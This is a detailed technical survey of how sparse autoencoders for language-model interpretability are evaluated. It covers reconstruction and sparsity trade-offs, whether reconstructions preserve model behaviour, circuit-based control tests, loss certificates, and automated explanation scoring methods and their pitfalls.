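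TopK, BatchTopK, gated and JumpReLU SAEs all came from attempts to improve reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues often found them hard to tell apart on the other metrics. In the researchers' first release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have the least absorption, but after the researchers improved their training, these SAEs had the most. The earlier ReLU SAEs probably showed little absorption because many of their latents were dead, which left too few specific latents to absorb anything.

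### Word meanings and random seeds

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on words with several meanings, such as "spring". It compares the most active latent for the same word in two contexts. A good SAE should have the same top latent when the meanings match and different ones when they don't. SAEs designed to improve the frontier were not reliably better at this. However, because the test compares only the top latents, an SAE with one strong latent for the word "spring" and weaker ones for the season and the coil would fail, even though it had separated the meanings.

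Two SAEs can also occupy nearly the same point on the sparsity–fidelity plot even when most latents in each have no counterpart in the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. Yet in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, explained variance differed by only about 0.001 between seeds.

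Latents that SAEs trained with different seeds don't share may still be real features, because if a model has far more features than the SAE has latents, two SAEs could each find a different subset. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found in two separately trained models suggests that at least some latents are reproducible. But Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity, so the design with the better frontier had the less stable dictionary. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

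*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training encourages the early latents to be general but doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

### Description length as an alternative

Width is missing from the usual plot, and the degenerate SAE exploits this. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting the bits needed to communicate an activation through the SAE. For each active latent, one has to send its value, which takes $B$ bits, and its identity, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits in a dictionary of $D$ latents. This gives an upper bound on the description length:

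$$\text{DL} \le L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the bound is $65\times(7+14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is about a quarter as long, but it reconstructs the activation with some error.

An infinitely wide dictionary no longer scores best, because identifying one of its latents would take infinitely many bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. At comparable accuracy, latents for line segments gave shorter descriptions than latents for memorised whole digits or tiny fragments.

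The bound doesn't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. A table with a separate latent for each of a billion training tokens would need only about 30 bits to identify the right one, far fewer than 1,405. The table would fail on new text, so a fair comparison has to use held-out data or count the dictionary's bits as well.

Minimizing description length can still select the wrong features. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the correct dictionary rebuilds everything with 1.4 active latents on average, which takes $1.4\times(7+1)$, or 11.2 bits. A dictionary of three latents, $a$, $b$ and their sum, uses only one at a time and takes $7+\log_2 3$, or 8.6 bits. It is equally accurate, but it treats the combination as a third feature. One latent can rebuild the combination here because the two features always have the same strength. If their strengths varied independently, one direction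 could not rebuild every combination.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object on more practical grounds that description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 also changes the error, so the criterion can't determine which L0 is right.

### Why researchers still train on reconstruction

These results don't show that reconstruction is a bad training objective. The SAE that recovered all 50 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model and the TopK SAE that recovered 99.9% of Korznikov's 3,200 features both learned them by minimising squared error at the right L0. The loss contained no information about which features were real. Because reconstruction needs no labels, it can train latents for concepts that nobody thought to test.

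Lower error has also accompanied better latents in some comparisons on language models. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the latents of wider SAEs were generally better at predicting the labels in their 61 tasks, and that TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU ones. On GPT-4, the latents became better predictors as training went on. These tasks cover only concepts the researchers expected to find, but the SAEs were trained without the labels.

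The evidence against using the frontier to choose between SAEs is strongest when the SAEs are already good. A large gap in reconstruction can reveal a design that trains badly, such as the standard ReLU SAEs in *SynthSAEBench*, which also did poorly on recovery. But a gap of two percentage points can result from a change that removes most of the absorption. The Matryoshka loss is still a sum of reconstruction errors, plus a term for dead latents, and Bussmann and colleagues only changed which latents had to do the reconstructing.

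## Whether a close reconstruction preserves the model's computation

Three claims about an SAE need separate evidence: that its output is close to the original activation, that the model behaves the same when that output replaces the activation, and that the latents are the variables the model uses.

An invented activation with three entries shows how a reconstruction can be close without preserving the model's computation. The first entry is 10 or −10, and later layers don't use it. The second is 1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural. The third is 1 for the present tense and −1 for the past. Later layers use number and tense separately to choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". All eight combinations of values are equally common.

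| Latents in the dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Same behaviour? | Same variables? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two for the first entry | 1 | 98% | No | No |
| Four, one for each pairing of number and tense | 1 | 2% | Yes | No |
| All six of the above | 2 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Two each for the first entry, number and tense | 3 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The first dictionary's output is very close to the activation, but the model can no longer predict the verb from it. The model predicts the verb correctly every time with the second dictionary, even though that output is far from the activation. The dictionary of six mixed latents reconstructs the activation exactly, so using it cannot change the model's behaviour. But, as with the latent for French recipes, deleting the "singular present" latent to remove the number would also remove the tense. This dictionary would still rank above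 the correct one in the last row on a sparsity–fidelity plot, because its L0 is lower.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether a reconstruction close to the original activation is enough to preserve the model's behaviour. Gurnee used SAEs with about 25,000 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation $x$, Gurnee measured the distance from $x$ to the SAE's output, then picked a random point at the same distance from $x$. If only distance mattered, replacing $x$ with either point should change the model's predictions by the same amount.

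The SAE's output changed the model's predictions much more than the random point did. Its KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Shrinkage didn't cause the gap, because the predictions hardly changed when Gurnee kept the activation's direction and only shortened it to the length of the SAE's output. Errors building up over many tokens didn't explain the gap either, since the SAE's output still had more than twice the effect when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token.

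Gurnee suggested several explanations. The SAEs might have been undertrained, or GPT-2 might be unusual. Some features might be nonlinear, or active too often to fit in a sparse code. For example, GPT-2 small uses about 20 dimensions to represent a token's position, so position alone could take up about 20 active latents.

The random errors might also have been an unfair comparison. If the model uses only half of its dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length has no effect. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so a random error would be about half as damaging as an error of the same size confined to the dimensions in use. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require GPT-2 small to use only about 170 of its 768 dimensions.

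A commenter on the post suggested that the gap between SAE errors and random errors might be a good sign. A random error in 768 dimensions has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, and later layers may filter out such small errors. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got some latent values wrong would instead concentrate its error in a few directions that matter. Gurnee replied that, if so, the SAE's output should be consistently worse than random points. But in tests with 500 random points per token, many SAE outputs were about as harmful as the average random point, and others were far worse.

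Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with a more realistic comparison. They set the direction of the error to the difference between two random vectors, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Both kinds of error changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's error did, although the match varied considerably between layers.

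The unfair comparison therefore seems to account for most of the gap Gurnee found. But the new result is not very favorable to SAEs, because on average their errors did about as much harm as arbitrary errors that resemble activations. If an SAE kept what the model uses and discarded only noise, its errors should do less harm.

Real activations also have some structure that a list of active latents leaves out. They tend to sit on plateaus, where a small change to the activation often has almost no effect on the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations made by adding up SAE latents. Matching the statistics and geometry of real latents made these activations more realistic, but they still lacked the plateaus.

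### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. No such map would work if the errors were random noise.

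A missing latent would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction $v$, of length 1, and the other features are perpendicular to it. The error on every token is $(v\cdot x)\,v$, which is a linear function of $x$. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, but the predicted error would then point along $x$, and the cosine similarity between the predicted error and $x$ was only about 0.5.

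Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error and measure it as a share of the activation's variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, while linear error shrank. This is consistent with the error floor in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4. Nonlinear error did fall when L0 rose, and in some other layers it also fell somewhat with width. Engels and colleagues' projection to much larger SAEs assumes that nonlinear error will stay constant as width increases.

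A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left more variance unexplained than one trained on the linear error (59% versus 54%), and its latents had slightly lower explanation scores. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn, though the differences are small.

Nonlinear error hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the SAE's output, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Replacing the encoder with a search for the best latents for each activation, with the dictionary fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear share almost unchanged. SAEs of different sizes also tended to have their largest errors on the same tokens. If these trends hold, making the dictionary wider at the same sparsity will not fully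 restore the model's behaviour.

### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made the model's behaviour the training target. Their end-to-end SAE never compares its output with the activation. At each training step, the frozen model runs with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and the loss is

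$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\,y) + \phi\sum_i |z_i|$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the original and spliced models' predictions and $\phi$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. In the example with number and tense, this loss gives the SAE no reason to spend latents on the first entry.

The end-to-end loss does not require the SAE to reproduce the model's original computation. The SAE could produce the right predictions by triggering a mechanism in later layers that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version, called end-to-end plus downstream, whose loss also includes the squared difference between each later layer's activations with and without the SAE's output spliced in.

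The table compares three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. Its last column gives the average length of each SAE's output relative to the activation's length, excluding the first token.

| Training | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss | Relative length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
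| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one. Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity on patterns in the data that matter little to the model's computation. But their baseline was a ReLU SAE, and newer designs trained on reconstruction also need fewer latents than ReLU SAEs.

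The end-to-end SAE's output was less than a third as long as the original activation. The model still works because each later layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Even after Braun and colleagues corrected for length, the end-to-end reconstructions were much worse than an ordinary SAE's, and the activations in later layers also differed more from the originals. When the downstream terms were added to the training loss, the later activations were about as accurate as with an ordinary SAE. Training either version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

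Two purely end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different dictionaries, whereas the ordinary and downstream versions learned similar dictionaries across seeds. Matching the output therefore did not determine which latents the SAE learned. Evidently, many sets of latents can produce the same predictions, so they cannot all be the model's own variables.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that end-to-end latents did not have stronger effects on the model than ordinary ones. They pushed activations along the directions of inactive latents. At an L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end directions changed the model's predictions least. Lee and Heimersheim warn that comparing the SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance at the same L0.

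When researchers replace several layers at once, the SAEs with the lowest reconstruction error may also not be the ones that best preserve the model's behaviour. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts each layer's activation linearly from an earlier layer's and trains the SAE only on the part that this prediction misses. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's loss better when several were used together.

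### A task with a known circuit

An average over ordinary text can hide a failure on a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, with one SAE in each pair trained on squared error and the other trained with a new method. In each pair, compared with the SAE trained on squared error, the other had a KL divergence 1–3% lower on web text but made the model 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to".

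Researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small does this task. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect the repeated name and its position. Others then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used this knowledge to build a dictionary by hand and see how close SAEs come to it.

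They described every prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. For each value $v$ of an attribute, the dictionary vector is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{attribute}=v] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The researchers reconstructed an activation by adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average. They changed "Mary" to "Anna" by subtracting the vector for "Mary" and adding the one for "Anna". This supervised dictionary supported the task well. More than 80% of the time, the model made the same prediction after an edit as it did when the researchers substituted the activation from a prompt that contained the new value.

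Makelov and colleagues then tested SAEs trained on activations from this task and SAEs trained on activations from general web text. They checked whether the model could still do the task using the reconstructions in place of the activations, and whether removing the reconstructions hurt the model as much as removing the task information from the activations did. The task-trained SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary on both tests, and the SAEs trained on web text did worse still.

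For each edit in the test of control, a search chose a limited number of latents to remove from the original activation and to add from the target one, whether or not those latents matched the three attributes. Changing up to six latents in the task-trained SAEs could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that isn't repeated. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes, which sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values.

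Many latents nevertheless had clear meanings that fitted the known roles of the attention heads. An SAE can therefore contain interpretable latents without giving precise control over the attributes they describe. Two errors in the task-trained SAEs help explain this lack of control. When an activation contained both names, the SAEs learned latents for the name with the slightly larger vectors and mostly missed the other. They also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting in a toy model, where an SAE with many random latents could achieve a lower training loss than the ideal SAE with two latents.

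The comparison favours the supervised dictionary because the researchers chose the attributes and then tested control over them. The search for edits also minimised the distance to the target activation, so it could have missed smaller edits that changed behaviour more. The SAEs were not well tuned: most of those trained on web text recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss, measured against a milder baseline than zero ablation. The supervised dictionary does show that a sparse, controllable description of these activations exists, so the SAEs' failure to find one was not due to the task itself.

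### A certificate for the spliced model

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tried to turn measurements of the spliced model into a guarantee. They used the loss with the SAE in place to derive a certificate, which is an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text.

It assumes that the model and the SAE are fixed and that the test sequences are independent samples from one distribution. It also needs a loss that cannot become infinite, so they mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They run every SAE with a TopK rule, whatever rule it was trained with. From a separate set of text, they collect a pool $G$ of all the latents that appear among the top $k$. The central inequality is

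$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \varepsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss, and $R(h_G)$ is its expected loss with an SAE that uses only latents in the pool. The gap $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference in loss that splicing causes. The last term accounts for new text that needs a latent outside the pool, which happens with probability $\eta$ and can change the loss by at most $\Delta$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The full certificate estimates each quantity from held-out sequences and adds a margin for sampling error. This margin shrinks as the sample grows.

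Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. For Llama-3-8B, a uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits, while the model without an SAE has a loss of 5.29 bits. They obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with about 2,000 to 5,000 test sequences, though the result for Llama depended heavily on the layer.

| Llama layer | Loss with SAE (bits) | Limit with unlimited test data (bits) | Same top prediction |
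| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 67% |

No amount of test data would make the certificate informative at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16 with the pools used. It fails only narrowly at layer 16, where latents outside the pool contribute 0.88 bits to its limit. A larger pool might be enough for that layer, since more calibration text nearly eliminated this term at layer 30.

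Reconstructions at later layers had effects closer to those of the original activations after zero or one further layers, and the remaining layers amplified the difference less. This is not a general rule, since the layer made little difference in GPT-2. The TopK rule may also have hurt some SAEs more than others.

The threshold for passing is very low. Layer 20 passes even though the spliced model and the original agree on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. Splicing almost always raises the loss, so $R(h_G)$ is roughly $R(M)+\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$ and the limit is roughly $R(M)+2\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$. For Llama, the limit stays below 16.97 bits until $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$ reaches about 5.8 bits. An SAE could therefore pass even if splicing it in cut the typical probability of the correct token, after mixing, to under 2% of its original value.

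Testing the model directly also gives a tighter bound on its loss than the certificate does. With 10,000 sequences, the direct bound is 5.5 bits, compared with 7.9 bits through the SAE at layer 30. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they aim to test the SAE. For that purpose, the gap itself, reported with a confidence interval, would be easier to interpret.

The guarantee covers only average loss on text like the test data, not what individual latents mean or do. The researchers also tested keeping each input's latent values but assigning them to the wrong latents, and the gap grew substantially. This shows that reconstruction depends on the learned directions, but they point out that the same could happen with a dictionary that has no interpretable latents.

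### Latents as separate parts

If latents are the model's variables, their effects should combine in a simple way. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B with six tasks, including subject–verb agreement. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them and measured the model's behaviour. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation so that it could not affect the result. They then fitted an additive model, in which each latent has a fixed effect, and calculated how much of the variation in behaviour it missed.

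As a control, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into other directions with the same span and sum. The learned latents had more nearly additive effects than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the additive model left 2% of the variation unexplained with the learned latents and 12% with the rotated ones. In a comparison of six SAEs, they found that this measure and reconstruction quality did not agree.

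The result is evidence that SAE directions are better units than arbitrary directions in the same space, but it can't show that they are the right units. The dictionary of six mixed latents in the example at the start of this section would pass the test perfectly, because no two of its number-and-tense latents are ever active at once, so it has no interactions to miss.

In the toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, where the true features are known, removing some latents had no effect, even though their decoder directions were correct. Adding the same directions to the activation did change the output as expected. The decoder had learned directions that the model uses, but these latents' activation values did not indicate whether the features were present.

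## How a language model explains a latent and scores the explanation

Computing an automated interpretability score takes two language models. The explainer reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short explanation, and the scorer uses that explanation to predict where the latent is active in other passages. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single neurons, and researchers began using it on SAEs later that year.

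### From activations to an explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline for explaining SAE latents. One of the explained latents is most active on the word "buffer" but also responds to "buff" and to the television show "Buffy".

The first step is to run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, 15% of them never fired in this sample, so the explainer had no activating examples for them.

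For each remaining latent, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) gets 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and the strength of the latent's response to each one listed. It then writes a concise description of what the passages have in common. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million latents this way costs about $200. Because the passages are so short, the explainer can't identify patterns that depend on longer stretches of text.

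The choice of passages affects the explanation. Given only the strongest activations of the "buffer" latent, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given a sample from all the activations, its explanation also included "buff" and "Buffy".

To test an explanation, Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. The active passages include ten from each decile of activation strength. The scorer reads the explanation with five shuffled passages at a time and predicts whether each one activates the latent, answering 1 or 0. The score is the share of correct answers.

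The explanation that included "buff" and "Buffy" for the "buffer" latent scored 0.93, and the narrower one scored 0.74. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive ones it rejects. If the scorer rejected every inactive passage, a score of 0.74 means it accepted only 48% of the active ones.

A wider sample can produce a worse explanation. For a latent that responds to descriptions of food, the explanation written from the strongest activations scored 0.89. The one written from a random sample was a vague statement about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54.

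### What each score measures

The test above gives the detection score. Other scores use the explanation differently.

| Score | What the scorer does with the explanation | Resulting number | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for every token | Correlation with the true activations | 0 |
| Detection | Judges whether a passage activates the latent | Accuracy or AUROC | 0.5 |
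| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | Accuracy or AUROC | 0.5 |
| Embedding | Ranks passages by their similarity to the explanation | AUROC | 0.5 |
| Surprisal | Ranks passages by how much the explanation helps a model predict their text | AUROC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly a passage expresses the concept | Average precision | Share of passages with the concept |

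AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. For accuracy, the chance level of 0.5 assumes equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues checked the chance level by giving the scorer explanations of the wrong latents. The median detection score was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for real explanations.

Simulation is the original score. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the scorer's prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation

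$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe how Bills and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the 20 inputs, out of 50,000, that most activated the neuron, and also simulated the activations. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text contains few useful tokens. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes the most activating passages with random ones. OpenAI reported in its announcement that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

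Testing one explanation on 100 passages by simulation takes about 497,000 input tokens if the scorer predicts one token at a time, compared with about 17,000 for detection. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the extra detail from simulation is unnecessary for SAEs. A latent is zero on almost every token, so a yes-or-no prediction should capture most of the variation in its activity.

Fuzzing is a yes-or-no version of simulation. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. In a 2024 version of the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI took seven active passages from each decile and marked the active tokens in five of them and random inactive tokens in the other two. For example, a passage about a buffer zone might have either "buffer" or "the" marked. Both versions would count as active in detection, but fuzzing requires the scorer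 to identify the active token.

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the explanation and each passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the explanation. It needs no judgement from a large model and costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, less than a tenth as much as detection.

Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. A language model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept in the explanation. After dropping the unclear cases rated 1, Puri and colleagues rank the rest by the latent's activation and compute

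$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of passages above the $j$-th activation threshold that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept-containing passages that lie above that threshold. Suppose four passages, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, are rated 2, 0, 2 and 0. The first passage with the concept contributes $0.5\times1$ and the second contributes $0.5\times\tfrac{2}{3}$, so the purity is 0.83.

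All these scores measure how well an explanation describes the text that activates a latent. Paulo and colleagues also define an intervention score, which measures how well the explanation describes the latent's effects on the model's output. They change the latent's value while the model generates text, and measure how much this raises the probability that a scorer assigns to the explanation after reading that text.

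### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed five of these scores for the same 800 explanations of latents from the Gemma 2 9B SAE. These are the rank correlations:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

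Scores that depend on individual tokens agree fairly well with each other, as do scores that depend on whole passages. Agreement between the two groups is weaker, though fuzzing and detection agree closely. The rank correlation between simulation and detection is 0.44, so an explanation's rank on simulation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its rank on detection.

The largest disagreements between scoring methods have understandable causes. For example, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the marked tokens were either part of a link or, most likely, unrelated to links, so the scorer could easily tell them apart. In the simulation test, the scorer had to predict which pieces of each link activated the latent, which the explanation didn't specify.

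Another explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is slightly worse than guessing. The latent responds to words such as "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". A scorer will accept a marked "is" as a match, but linking verbs occur in nearly all English text, so it can't use the explanation to tell active passages from inactive ones.

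Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). Because the raters judged explanations against individual passages, they had little chance to notice if an explanation would also fit many passages where the latent is inactive.

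### Precision, recall and "don't stop"

An explanation's recall is the share of the latent's activations that it predicts, and its precision is the share of its predicted activations that are correct. Gao and colleagues give the example of a neuron, from the study by Bills and colleagues, that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that matched every "stop" still got a high simulation score, despite its low precision.

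Suppose a latent behaves this way, and a text contains the word "stop" 400 times, with 60 after "don't", 40 after "can't" and 300 elsewhere. The latent has the same nonzero value on the 100 that follow "don't" or "can't" and is zero on everything else. If the scorer applies each explanation perfectly, the results are roughly as follows.

| | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 25% | 100% |
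| Recall | 100% | 60% |
| Simulation on the whole text | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Simulation on active passages only | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Detection with random inactive passages | about 1.00 | 0.80 |

For rare yes-or-no events, the correlation is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$. Across the whole text, the broad explanation does worse because three quarters of its predictions are wrong. But if the test uses only passages that activate the latent, the 300 other uses of "stop" mostly disappear. The broad explanation then makes no mistakes, while the narrow one still misses every "can't stop".

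Adding random inactive passages barely helps, because a random passage is unlikely to contain "stop". EleutherAI likewise noted that the random counterexamples in its own detection and fuzzing tests are a weak test of precision. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

Testing an explanation only on passages from the strongest activations can also hide poor recall. The narrower explanation of the "buffer" latent would probably have scored well on such a test, since the explainer wrote it from the strongest activations. Explainers given only strong activations tend to write narrow explanations, and a test drawn from the same activations can't detect what those explanations leave out. Paulo and colleagues therefore sample the test passages from every decile.

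Measuring precision properly requires passages that fit the explanation but might not activate the latent. EleutherAI proposed one source: passages that activate other latents with similar decoder directions. The test for a "don't stop" latent might then include other uses of "stop".

A language model can also write test passages from the explanation. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 explanations, and for many explanations the passages did not activate the latent. Puri and colleagues use a similar test, called clarity, which compares the latent's activations on passages written to fit the description with its activations on random natural text. One latent responded to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Its purity was high because the natural passages included few other mentions of belts, but its clarity was low.

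Gao and colleagues instead used explanations that a program could check without a language model. For each activating passage, their method finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then replaces individual tokens to see which ones the activation depends on. This produces a set of word patterns with gaps. One latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Testing such patterns on large amounts of text takes little compute, but they can't express an idea such as sarcasm.

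### When answering "none" scores 71%

The meaning of a score also depends on the mix of test passages. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 1,000 live latents per SAE. The test for each latent has 14 passages of 128 tokens. Two contain the latent's strongest activations, two are sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and ten are chosen at random. The score is the judge's accuracy across these passages.

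If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that answers "none" every time gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. A wrong explanation can therefore score 71% even when the judge applies it correctly. For example, if a latent for legal language is explained as "Icelandic place names", the judge will find no match in any of the 14 passages.

This floor is lower for latents that fire often. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, spread evenly through the text, about 12% of random 128-token passages will activate it. Answering "none" then scores 63% on average, compared with about 70% for a latent active on one token in 10,000.

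The informative scores therefore lie mostly between 71% and 100%, a difference of just four passages. A score of 86%, or 12 out of 14, could mean that the judge recognised half of the active passages. On the balanced test used by Paulo and colleagues, the same accuracy would mean recognising at least 72% of them. A score of 0.74 is clearly above chance on the balanced test but close to the floor in SAEBench.

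Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones, would solve this problem. A scorer that always gives the same answer gets 50%, regardless of how many passages are active. EleutherAI used it for a test with 50 active and 20 inactive passages, where calling every passage active would otherwise have scored 71%.

### Whether the score belongs to the latent

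Each score depends on a particular explanation, although papers often report the average score as a property of an SAE. The same food latent scored 0.54 or 0.89 depending on which passages the explainer saw. A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the explainer missed it, or that the scorer misunderstood the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) also found that a single latent's score can change considerably with the text and the random sample.

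Puri and colleagues compared two sets of descriptions for the same neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so that differences in score would reflect the descriptions rather than the neurons. The first set came from an explainer that other researchers had trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many descriptions in this set had low purity. The second set, which Puri and colleagues generated from the strongest activations, had slightly lower clarity but much higher purity. Keeping only the tenth of neurons with the best simulation scores in the first set hardly improved clarity and lowered purity. Training the explainer on high-scoring descriptions had evidently produced descriptions suited to the simulation score.

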